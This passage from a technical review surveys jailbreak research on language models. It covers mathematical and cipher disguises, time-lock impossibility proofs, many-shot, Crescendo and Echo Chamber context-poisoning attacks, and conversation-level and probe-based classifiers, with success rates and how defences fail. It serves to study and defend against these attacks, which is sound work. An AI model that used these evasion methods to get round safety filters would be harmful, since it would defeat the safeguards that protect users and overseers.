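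Another approach, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is to have a second model restate symbolic prompts in plain language before they reach the target, so that an ordinary filter can read them. *SAID* (2025) describes a related defence in which the target model itself states the aims behind a prompt. The system then tests each aim separately and acts if the model refuses any of them. Its designers chose this rule because they considered a missed attack worse than an unnecessary refusal.

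The May paper described its translator only as a concept. Two months later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on that paper, built and tested one in *Blind, Not Weak*. The target model restates each request in a sentence or two without answering it, and a separate filter screens the restatement. The researchers tried five filters with two small open models that accept both text and images. They used eleven known disguises, including mathematical ones and images that a text filter can't process, and counted an attack as successful if any of the eleven worked.

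Restating the request made most of the disguises, including the mathematical ones, much less successful individually, but it did far less to stop an attacker who could choose among all eleven. With no filter, that attacker succeeded on 89% of requests to one model and 94% to the other. The best filter alone lowered these rates to 66% and 82%. The best combination of filter and translator lowered them to 68% and 70%, so it improved on the best filter alone for only one of the two models.

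Translation can remove evidence that a filter needs. In one part of the test, a direct transcript of the disguised material kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, while the translator's plain restatement kept about 40%. With one of the filters, adding the translator raised the attacker's success rate from 66% to 78%.

Filters can screen both the original material and the restatement, and block the request if either looks harmful. This reduced the attacker's success rate with every filter, to between 43% and 69%, but also blocked more harmless requests. With three of the five filters, the complete system refused between 83% and 91% of harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations in the main experiment reduced the attacker's success rate to 40% while keeping false refusals below 70%.

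These refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark built to provoke false refusals, and the two models refused 26% and 60% of them before the researchers added any filter. The team also tested only small open models, and larger ones might translate more accurately. A translator ten times the size still had the same trade-off, although the researchers ran it on only nine of the eleven disguises. Translation also nearly doubled the time the system took, whereas undoing a known encoding takes a fraction of a millisecond.

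The team found that it had mistakenly given two rival defences in its comparison the original, undisguised request, which a real filter never receives. Correcting this changed their results by at most seven percentage points, but a similar mistake in other tests could easily make a filter look better at recovering meaning than it is.

*DoubtProbe* raises a different objection, that these defences become fragile when an attacker targets the recovery step. The translator is also a language model, and a misleading prompt can make it give the filter a harmless summary of a harmful request. Screening the original request as well gives some protection, but adds the false positives just described.

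All five filters in *Blind, Not Weak* screened only requests, so the results don't cover exchange classifiers, which read the request and reply together, or filters that check only the reply.

### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

Filters usually have to use much less compute than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can let some harmful requests through no matter how the filter is trained.

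The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. Making a puzzle is quick, but nobody can solve it much faster than the set time. Suppose a harmful instruction is inside such a puzzle, and the model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't. Until someone solves the puzzle, the prompt is indistinguishable from a harmless one. For any filter F that runs significantly faster than the model,

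|Pr[F accepts a harmless prompt] − Pr[F accepts a sealed harmful prompt]| ≈ 0

A filter that lets nearly all the harmless prompts through must therefore let nearly all the harmful ones through as well.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, models with this weakness can exist, but the theorem doesn't show that any real chatbot has it. Ball and colleagues constructed a model for the purpose and accept that its behaviour may be contrived, though they reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial in cryptography have often turned up later in real attacks. That's a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. The proof also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Such a filter would be expensive, and its developers would have to make sure that it was safe too.

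Ball and colleagues' impossibility result for output filters concerns cases where it's hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise. The answers in the MathPrompt study seem closer to the easy cases, since the judge model's verdicts usually matched people's. But the judge was also given the original question, which made its task easier.

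NIST announced a separate proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive prompt. It also called on developers to keep monitoring and updating their defences. Neither proof establishes how often attacks will succeed, but both are reasons to doubt that a developer could complete a list of disguises and then rely on a small filter to block them.

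### What is known about recent models

Familiar ciphers now almost always fail against some models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that a set of static disguises, including ciphers, succeeded 0.17% and 0.04% of the time on two of Anthropic's 2026 models. The set contained no mathematical restatements, so these figures are not evidence about MathPrompt. A fixed encoding follows the same rule every time, so a developer can cover it with training examples or decode it automatically, but every restated request is a new problem with its own wording and structure. Franco also required four out of five judge models to agree that a reply was harmful. The studies of mathematical attacks used one judge, so their rates would probably have been lower under the same standard.

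Even for ciphers, the near-zero rates apply only to the ones tested. Rivasseau (2026) found in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that newer frontier models can learn unfamiliar ciphers without further training, and that their safety training then has much less effect or none. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reports on a technique that keeps malicious instructions encrypted until they reach an environment the system trusts.

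There appears to be no published test of mathematical restatement on the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent evidence comes from the May comparison, which included GPT-5, and from the small open models in *Blind, Not Weak*. GPT-5's result gives some reason to expect improvement, and a model that reasons before it replies has more opportunity to notice what a problem is about. But a model that is better at mathematics can also understand restatements that an older one could not. A low attack success rate on a new model could mean that it recognised the harmful problems, failed to understand them, or started refusing mathematics. Researchers would have to include harmless problems in the same notation to find out which.

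## Context poisoning and long conversations

Unlike ciphers and mathematical restatements, which disguise a single request, context poisoning manipulates the conversation leading up to the request. It can therefore succeed even when no individual message contains anything a filter should block.

### Why earlier turns matter

At turn t of a conversation, a chatbot's reply is

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

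where M is the model, q_t is the user's latest message, and H_{t−1} is everything the user and the model have written so far. The model's own replies are part of that history and influence what it writes next. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence for long conversations, describes this influence as momentum that builds from turn to turn.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe with 500 calories. Over the next ten messages, the person asks for small changes, such as a little more butter, some cheese or a slightly larger portion. Each change adds about 90 calories, so the last recipe has about 1,400. A filter that checks one message at a time finds only small, reasonable changes. The chatbot may miss the problem too, because each request builds on the chatbot's previous recipe. The drift is obvious only to someone who compares the last recipe with the original request.

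The chatbot has the whole conversation but fails because it gives too much weight to the latest part. The filter fails because it never receives the earlier messages. A filter that read the whole conversation could catch the drift even if the chatbot remained just as easy to lead.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this type of failure conversational risk accumulation. Their definition uses two scores. One, g(t), rates a turn on its own, and the other, G(t), rates it in light of everything before it. A conversation that breaks the rules as a whole fits the definition if

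max g(t) < τ and max G(t) ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the levels at which each score raises an alarm. In the recipe example, no single change would raise g enough, but a running total of calories would raise G. Since the definition depends on the scores, a better filter for single messages would leave fewer conversations that fit it. It also covers more than context poisoning. For instance, a chatbot might reveal several facts about a person that are harmless separately but identify the person when combined.

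### Many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo

At the start of 2023, a typical model could read about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly a long essay. By April 2024, some could read a million, or several long novels. Anil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that these longer inputs made a new attack possible. The attacker puts many invented exchanges, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, before the real question. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports tests with up to 256 exchanges. A handful usually had no effect, but harmful replies became more common once the number was large enough.

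The effect followed a power law, which in simplified form is

−log p(n) ≈ C n^(−α)

where p(n) is the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer after n examples, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. To see what this means, suppose α is 0.5 and the probability is 1% at some number of examples. Four times as many examples would raise it to 10%, and sixteen times as many to about 32%. The underlying change is smooth, although someone who only counts harmful replies may see almost none for a while and then a rapid rise. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of relationship in a small open model from Meta.

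Anthropic connects the result to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. If a prompt contains restaurant reviews labelled "good" or "bad", the model can usually label the next one. Performance on harmless tasks like this also followed a power law as the number of examples grew. Larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, and they often needed fewer examples before they gave harmful answers. Together, the similar curves and the result for larger models make it likely, though not certain, that the two effects have the same cause. If so, developers can't easily remove the weakness without damaging an ability users rely on.

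Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem fit this explanation. Training the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack only increased the number of examples needed. The formula would predict this if training raised C but left α unchanged. With α at 0.5, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples an attacker needed to reach the same probability. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. One likely reason is that the whole attack arrives in a single prompt, so a filter can examine all of it at once. Anthropic was still studying how much these measures reduced the model's usefulness.

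*Great, Now Write an Article About That*, a 2024 paper by Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, introduced Crescendo, an attack in which a conversation starts innocently and escalates gradually. Microsoft told the affected companies about it and changed its own defences. SC Media reported that the changes included a filter that checks the pattern of a conversation and a separate model trained to detect adversarial content in prompts and replies.

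A defence that works against single prompts may be much less effective against a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model with "circuit breakers", which are meant to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful text. Earlier research had found that various single-turn attacks succeeded against circuit breakers only 3.8% of the time on average, but in this test 54.2% of automated Crescendo conversations succeeded. The two figures come from different tests, and the judge model's verdicts in the Crescendo test sometimes differed from the researchers' own, but judging errors alone probably don't explain such a large difference.

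Spreading a request over several turns doesn't always help an attacker. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), multi-turn prompts succeeded 24.1% of the time and their single-turn counterparts 21.0%. The difference between formats was larger for some models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and some worked only as single prompts. Testing just one format would have missed some of the failures.

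### Echo Chamber

In June 2025 NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells protection for language-model applications, announced Echo Chamber, an attack that gradually leads a model to poison its own context with its replies. According to SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context*, NeuralTrust traced the weakness to how models keep track of context, interpret vague references and draw inferences across turns. Chatbots need these abilities for ordinary conversation.

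NeuralTrust made 200 attempts on each of five models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* reports a success rate of over 90% in four of the eight categories of harm and over 40% in the other four. The company has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need protection. It also defined success broadly, as any harmful, restricted or policy-violating content that came without a refusal or warning, even if the reply was inaccurate or useless. Profanity was one of the categories.

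A later and much more detailed paper, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), tested seven OpenAI and Google models on 12 harmful tasks. Three of its four authors work at NeuralTrust. Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of attempts, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for an older attack that uses a single fixed prompt. Echo Chamber's overall rate was lower than in June 2025, but the models, tasks and judging all differed, so the drop doesn't show that models had become safer.

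The sample was small. Judging by the percentages for individual models, Echo Chamber succeeded in 36 of 80 attempts and Crescendo in 24 of 84. Twelve tasks on seven models should give 84 attempts for each attack, so four of Echo Chamber's seem to be missing. The paper mentions that the attacking model sometimes refused, which may be why. If those four count as failures, Echo Chamber's rate falls to about 43%, still well above Crescendo's. On the two GPT-5 models, the most recent in the test, both attacks succeeded about a fifth of the time.

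Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro conducted the attacks and judged the results. Alobaid and colleagues added a second round of automated judging to reduce false successes, and checked the highest-performing prompts by hand. They acknowledge that the attack needs testing on a wider range of tasks. No researchers unconnected to NeuralTrust appear to have published a test of Echo Chamber.

### How large the gap is

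Cisco, which sells AI security products, has published one of the larger comparisons of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) gave each of 15 closed models 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks 7.89% to 88.30%.

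Single-prompt and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models, three of which resisted attacks better in conversations than in single prompts. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% in conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.89%. A low rate on single prompts was therefore a poor guide to how a model would do in a conversation. Settings also affected the results, and turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%.

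These gaps don't isolate the effect of having a conversation, because the two tests used different prompts. The rates are also a poor measure of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Cisco chose its prompts partly for their known high success rates. The models ran without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would have. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Cisco study, used automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks on eight models whose weights anyone can download, and found vulnerabilities in all of them.

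Multi-turn results also depend heavily on how many chances the attacker gets. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested Crescendo and four other published methods on 159 harmful requests. They first ran each method with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then limited all five to ten exchanges and no restarts. Under the limit, some methods' success rates fell by more than 30 percentage points, while Crescendo's changed by no more than about five.

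The choice of judge mattered at least as much. When the researchers required three judge models to agree, one method's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. With both the limit and the three judges, the five methods succeeded 7.6% to 25.2% of the time on GPT-5 and 17.6% to 67.3% of the time on the three older models. The models remained vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation, but much of the difference between published methods had come from how their inventors tested them.

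*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest collections of multi-turn attacks, contains 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 harmful aims. A model wrote the user's side of each one in advance, and the researchers kept the conversations that succeeded often enough against a set of test models, so high success rates partly reflect this selection. The collection is useful for finding subjects on which a model is weak, but it doesn't test adaptive attacks, because its scripted messages can't respond to what the model says.

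*APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment agents, suggests that length alone doesn't make conversations dangerous. It compared single-turn and multi-turn attempts to make agents send money without permission. At the middle difficulty levels, with no protection beyond the model itself, 10 of 36,637 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of 34,913 multi-turn ones. One category of attack accounted for 112 of the 130, and without that category the totals were 9 and 18. Most of the apparent advantage of multi-turn attempts therefore came from one technique. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because an unauthorised payment is a different kind of failure from a harmful answer.

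### Judging the whole conversation

The most direct defence is to give a filter the full transcript. Mishra and colleagues tested three language models as filters of this kind and compared them with CRA-Net, a small model they built to track risk from turn to turn. They scored each on how well it ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On artificial conversations like those used to train CRA-Net, all three language models scored close to 1.

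The team then tried 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless conversations of the same length. Of two existing filters that read everything, Qwen3Guard, an open model, scored 0.997 and Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.695. CRA-Net, the purpose-built tracker, scored 0.919. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so a filter could have gained some of its score by recognising differences in style. Mishra and colleagues found a more obvious flaw in an older test set, where counting turns gave a perfect score because every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn.

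Reading everything becomes expensive as a conversation grows. If each turn has L tokens and the filter rereads the transcript every time, the total after T turns is

L(1 + 2 + … + T) = L × T(T + 1) / 2

If each turn has length L, a filter that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 1,275L of text over 50 turns, compared with 50L for a filter that reads each turn once. Storing earlier results can reduce the computation, but the filter still has to keep a long history available for every active conversation.

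### Adding up risk across turns

Keeping a short running record of the conversation takes less computation. The framework by Mishra and colleagues tracks how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. A weighted average of these three signals scored only about 0.60 on the same scale, so the team trained CRA-Net to combine them.

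A running score also needs a threshold for stopping the conversation. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, offer a way to choose one with a statistical guarantee. A developer collects n malicious conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each. The system then chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least a fraction

γ(n + 1) / n

of them before that reply reaches the user. With 99 conversations and γ set to 95%, the threshold has to stop 95 of them. A new malicious conversation of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of being stopped in time.

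The guarantee holds only if new conversations come from the same mix as the collected ones. It still holds when attackers adapt during a conversation, as long as the attackers in the collection adapted in the same way. It no longer applies if attackers study the system and change their methods. The guarantee also places no limit on false positives, since a system that stopped every conversation at the start would satisfy it. The number of harmless conversations stopped depends on how good the score is. The researchers reduced this number by combining existing classifiers with a measure of how unusual a conversation is compared with harmless ones.

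False alarms are a particular problem in long conversations because each turn is another chance for one. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 50 turns has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Ending the conversation at the first alarm would therefore be severe, and Mishra and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as a warning or a switch to stricter rules.

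Written rules are another option. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, break a conversation into 15 kinds of fact, such as whether the user has established a harmful aim or the model has given procedural detail. Ten rules then specify forbidden combinations within a turn or across neighbouring turns. A typical pattern in their notation is

F(p ∧ X q)

which means that at some point p is true in one turn and q is true in the next. In the recipe example, p could be "the total is close to the limit" and q "the chatbot adds more butter". Facts about the earlier conversation can carry over, so a rule about two neighbouring turns can still take account of something much older.

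No rule can trigger on the user's messages alone, because each also requires substantive help from the model. This protects people who merely raise a sensitive subject. When a rule does trigger, the system records which turns and facts were responsible, so a reviewer can check the decision. To block harmful replies, the system has to check each reply before showing it, so the user can't read the text as the model writes it. The rules also have to be narrow enough to allow harmless discussion but broad enough to catch rephrased attacks. Li and colleagues report better detection than several open filter models while limiting false positives, but the rules can only be as reliable as the step that turns ordinary language into facts.

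### Limiting what stays in the context

Operators can also reduce how much earlier text reaches the model. Anthropic notes that a shorter context window would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but it would also stop people from working with long documents. Some products already remove old material from memory, repeat their safety instructions during a conversation, or end it after repeated violations. If a product also removes old turns from the history its filter receives, the filter can't check the early part of an attack, even though that part still affects later replies.

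Lowering the authority of stored text may be better than deleting it. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) tested this on agents with access to a malicious tool. Without protection, the agents used the tool in every trial. A strong defensive label on the tool reduced this to zero, but agents that also had a stored memory of the tool working well used it in 60% of trials. Adding a statement that downgraded the memory reduced the rate to 1.7%, or one trial in 60. In a separate experiment without the stored memory, repeated pressure from the user overcame the label in at most 8.3% of trials.

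The memory's effect varied between the underlying models, and the danger came from a tool rather than from a user seeking harmful answers. A chatbot should also rely on some stored information, such as a user's allergy, and a general instruction to discount old information could make it ignore that too.

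## Classifiers that screen prompts and replies

Most of the filters described so far are research prototypes or open models tested in a laboratory. Anthropic has published a fuller account of classifiers built for a commercial chatbot, including how it trained them, how much computing power they use and how often people got past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original system in January 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor a year later.

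Both systems focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on universal jailbreaks in particular. Sharma and colleagues reason that a person without scientific training would need help with many steps of a long technical process, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A technique that works on nearly every question is therefore much more dangerous than one that extracts a single answer, which is of limited use to such a person.

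### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language that specifies which subjects the classifiers should block and which they should allow. The chemistry version allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. The list includes permitted subjects to limit false positives, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

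Anthropic uses a language model that was not trained to refuse requests to turn these rules into examples. The model writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them, and another model removes any refusals. Anthropic makes more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated red-teaming process adds new attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns. The training data also includes many harmless requests collected from contractors.

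The rewriting targets mismatched generalisation by teaching the classifier to give the same content the same label in many forms. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers generally detected more attacks if they were larger or had trained on more data or more kinds of rewriting. The written rules also make the system easier to update, because developers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

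### Stopping a reply midway

The original system used separate input and output classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The output classifier received only the reply, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block harmful requests and prompts meant to make the reply impossible to understand on its own.

Chatbots normally display a reply while they are still writing it, and holding back the text until a check had finished would make them feel slow. The output classifier therefore updates its estimate after every token:

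p_t = P(the complete reply is harmful | its first t tokens)

If p_t rises above a set threshold, the system stops the reply. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates for four successive tokens would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.71 and 0.30. The reply ends at the third token, so the lower estimate that would have followed makes no difference. To reflect this, Anthropic trains the classifier on the highest estimate so far:

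m_t = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t)

Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, because each example adjusts the estimate at only one token. Anthropic first trains the estimate at every token, then gradually shifts to the maximum.

The classifier can't remove text already on the user's screen, so the software around it has to stop a reply as soon as the classifier flags it. During the first red-teaming programme, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

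### Red-teaming and costs of the original system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and estimates that 183 were active. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got the model to answer them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate combines usage logs with the hours participants reported, which may be too high.

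A judge model scored each answer against answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, though nine contained successful answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained successful answers to more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Many of the apparent successes probably came from exploiting the scoring, for example with very long answers that earned points for general technical detail.

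The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That rate was too high for a commercial product, so the team built a cheaper version that permitted more subjects and used new thresholds. In an automated test, the new version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

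These results and the thousands of hours of red-teaming, which are often cited together, come from different systems. The version that needs less compute covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty participants never attacked it. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the broader rules from the red-teaming, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The figure of 0.38 points is also imprecise. It amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so sampling error alone could put the true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

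The team also replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts to estimate what each layer contributed. The attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. The classifiers evidently blocked far more of these prompts than safety training did, although the sample came from attacks on one prototype.

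Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers. The January 2025 paper reports none, so Anthropic is presumably referring to a later programme.

### Exchange classifiers

Further testing showed that the original system could miss content whose harm was apparent only when the prompt and reply were read together, because it checked them separately. For example, the reply "Yes, but only twice a day" may be good or terrible advice, depending on the question.

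An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the reply. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the growing reply every few tokens with the prompt still available. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, and found that their existing input classifier could do the job without special training. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the replies. Storing the computation already done on the prompt kept the increase from being larger.

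To compare the systems, the team ran more bounty programmes with eight target questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as a technique that got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one technique got all eight answers past the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

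### Cascades

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a classifier that needs a lot of compute on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because an alarm leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

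In Anthropic's two-stage version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the better one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The first-stage classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, so reducing its compute would save more than sending fewer exchanges to the second stage. The original exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the complete two-stage system. Part of the saving came from the cascade, and part from Anthropic's move to newer models and more efficient software.

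A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. In the bounty programme, participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as with the exchange classifier alone. None of them answered all eight questions in the required detail.

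A conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents this two-stage version as a production-grade system and cites the bounty result as evidence of protection against universal jailbreaks. But in a footnote to the full paper, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. That the bounty participants failed was therefore not good evidence that a well-equipped team would fail too.

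Anthropic also gives outside specialists access to its systems. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes ongoing tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Cunningham and colleagues thank both bodies for red-teaming versions of the classifiers, but don't identify the experts who broke the two-stage version.

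### Linear probes

Most classifiers process text from scratch, even though the chatbot already does a lot of computation on every token. A probe is a classifier that reuses the chatbot's activations, the numbers the chatbot has already computed from the text. In 2025, Anthropic found that simple probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the chatbot's size while adding almost no computation.

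The probe in the 2026 system is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The second line converts the score z_t into a probability between 0 and 1. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

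Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one high score could block a harmless reply. During training, the team therefore averages the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Averaging reduces the effect of an isolated high score while preserving consistently high scores. Suppose a harmless chemistry answer scores −2 on each of 15 tokens and +10 on one alarming word. The average is −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%, whereas the word alone would have scored nearly 100%. A harmful passage that scores +2 on every token also averages +2, or about 88%. In deployment, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

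The team found that averaging over too many tokens made the probe worse. Google DeepMind had a more extreme version of this problem with probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested the probes on cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of these requests because the harmless text diluted the signal. Some probes that used the highest score from individual tokens missed almost none, but one of them wrongly flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. The researchers preferred a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.03% of the attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless prompts.

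Anthropic's probe also has to learn from labels that apply to an entire exchange. Imagine two conversations that open with the same question about storing cleaning products, after which only one turns to making poison. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the probe towards 50% for both. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the error at each token a weight of

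v_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_k/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the probe scores, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless opening has a low score, so it hardly counts in training, and the probe can correctly treat it as harmless. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm can stop the reply. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together worked best.

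The best probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other, so the probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes.

The final system uses the probe to screen everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. It then combines their scores:

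z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange +1, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives it −3, which suggests it is harmless, the combined score is −0.8 because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's.

### How the versions compare

Cunningham and colleagues report the results for all four systems. Costs are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
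|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system used less than one-fortieth of the computation of the first exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The reduction in computation is the clearest improvement, because it is far too large to be a measurement error.

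The evidence on robustness is encouraging but more limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. That vulnerability didn't yield answers to all eight questions in the required detail. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce three to four vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which makes a real improvement over the old design more likely. These counts are too small to show that the final version is more robust than the two before it.

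The programmes also differed in ways that a rate per query doesn't account for. Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the two-stage system. It also gave the later participants sample questions and scoring guides, which should have made their attacks more efficient. The systems protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model they protect.

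Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The 0.38% came from the chemistry-only system of 2025, measured on a small sample. The 0.05% came from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the results. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design on real traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%. Refusals fell by about a third from that baseline, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

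### Missed harm and false positives

All of these classifiers produce a score, and developers have to decide how high a score should lead to a refusal. For a score s and a threshold h,

missed harm = share of harmful exchanges with s < h

false positives = share of harmless exchanges with s ≥ h

Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both missed harm and mistaken blocks.

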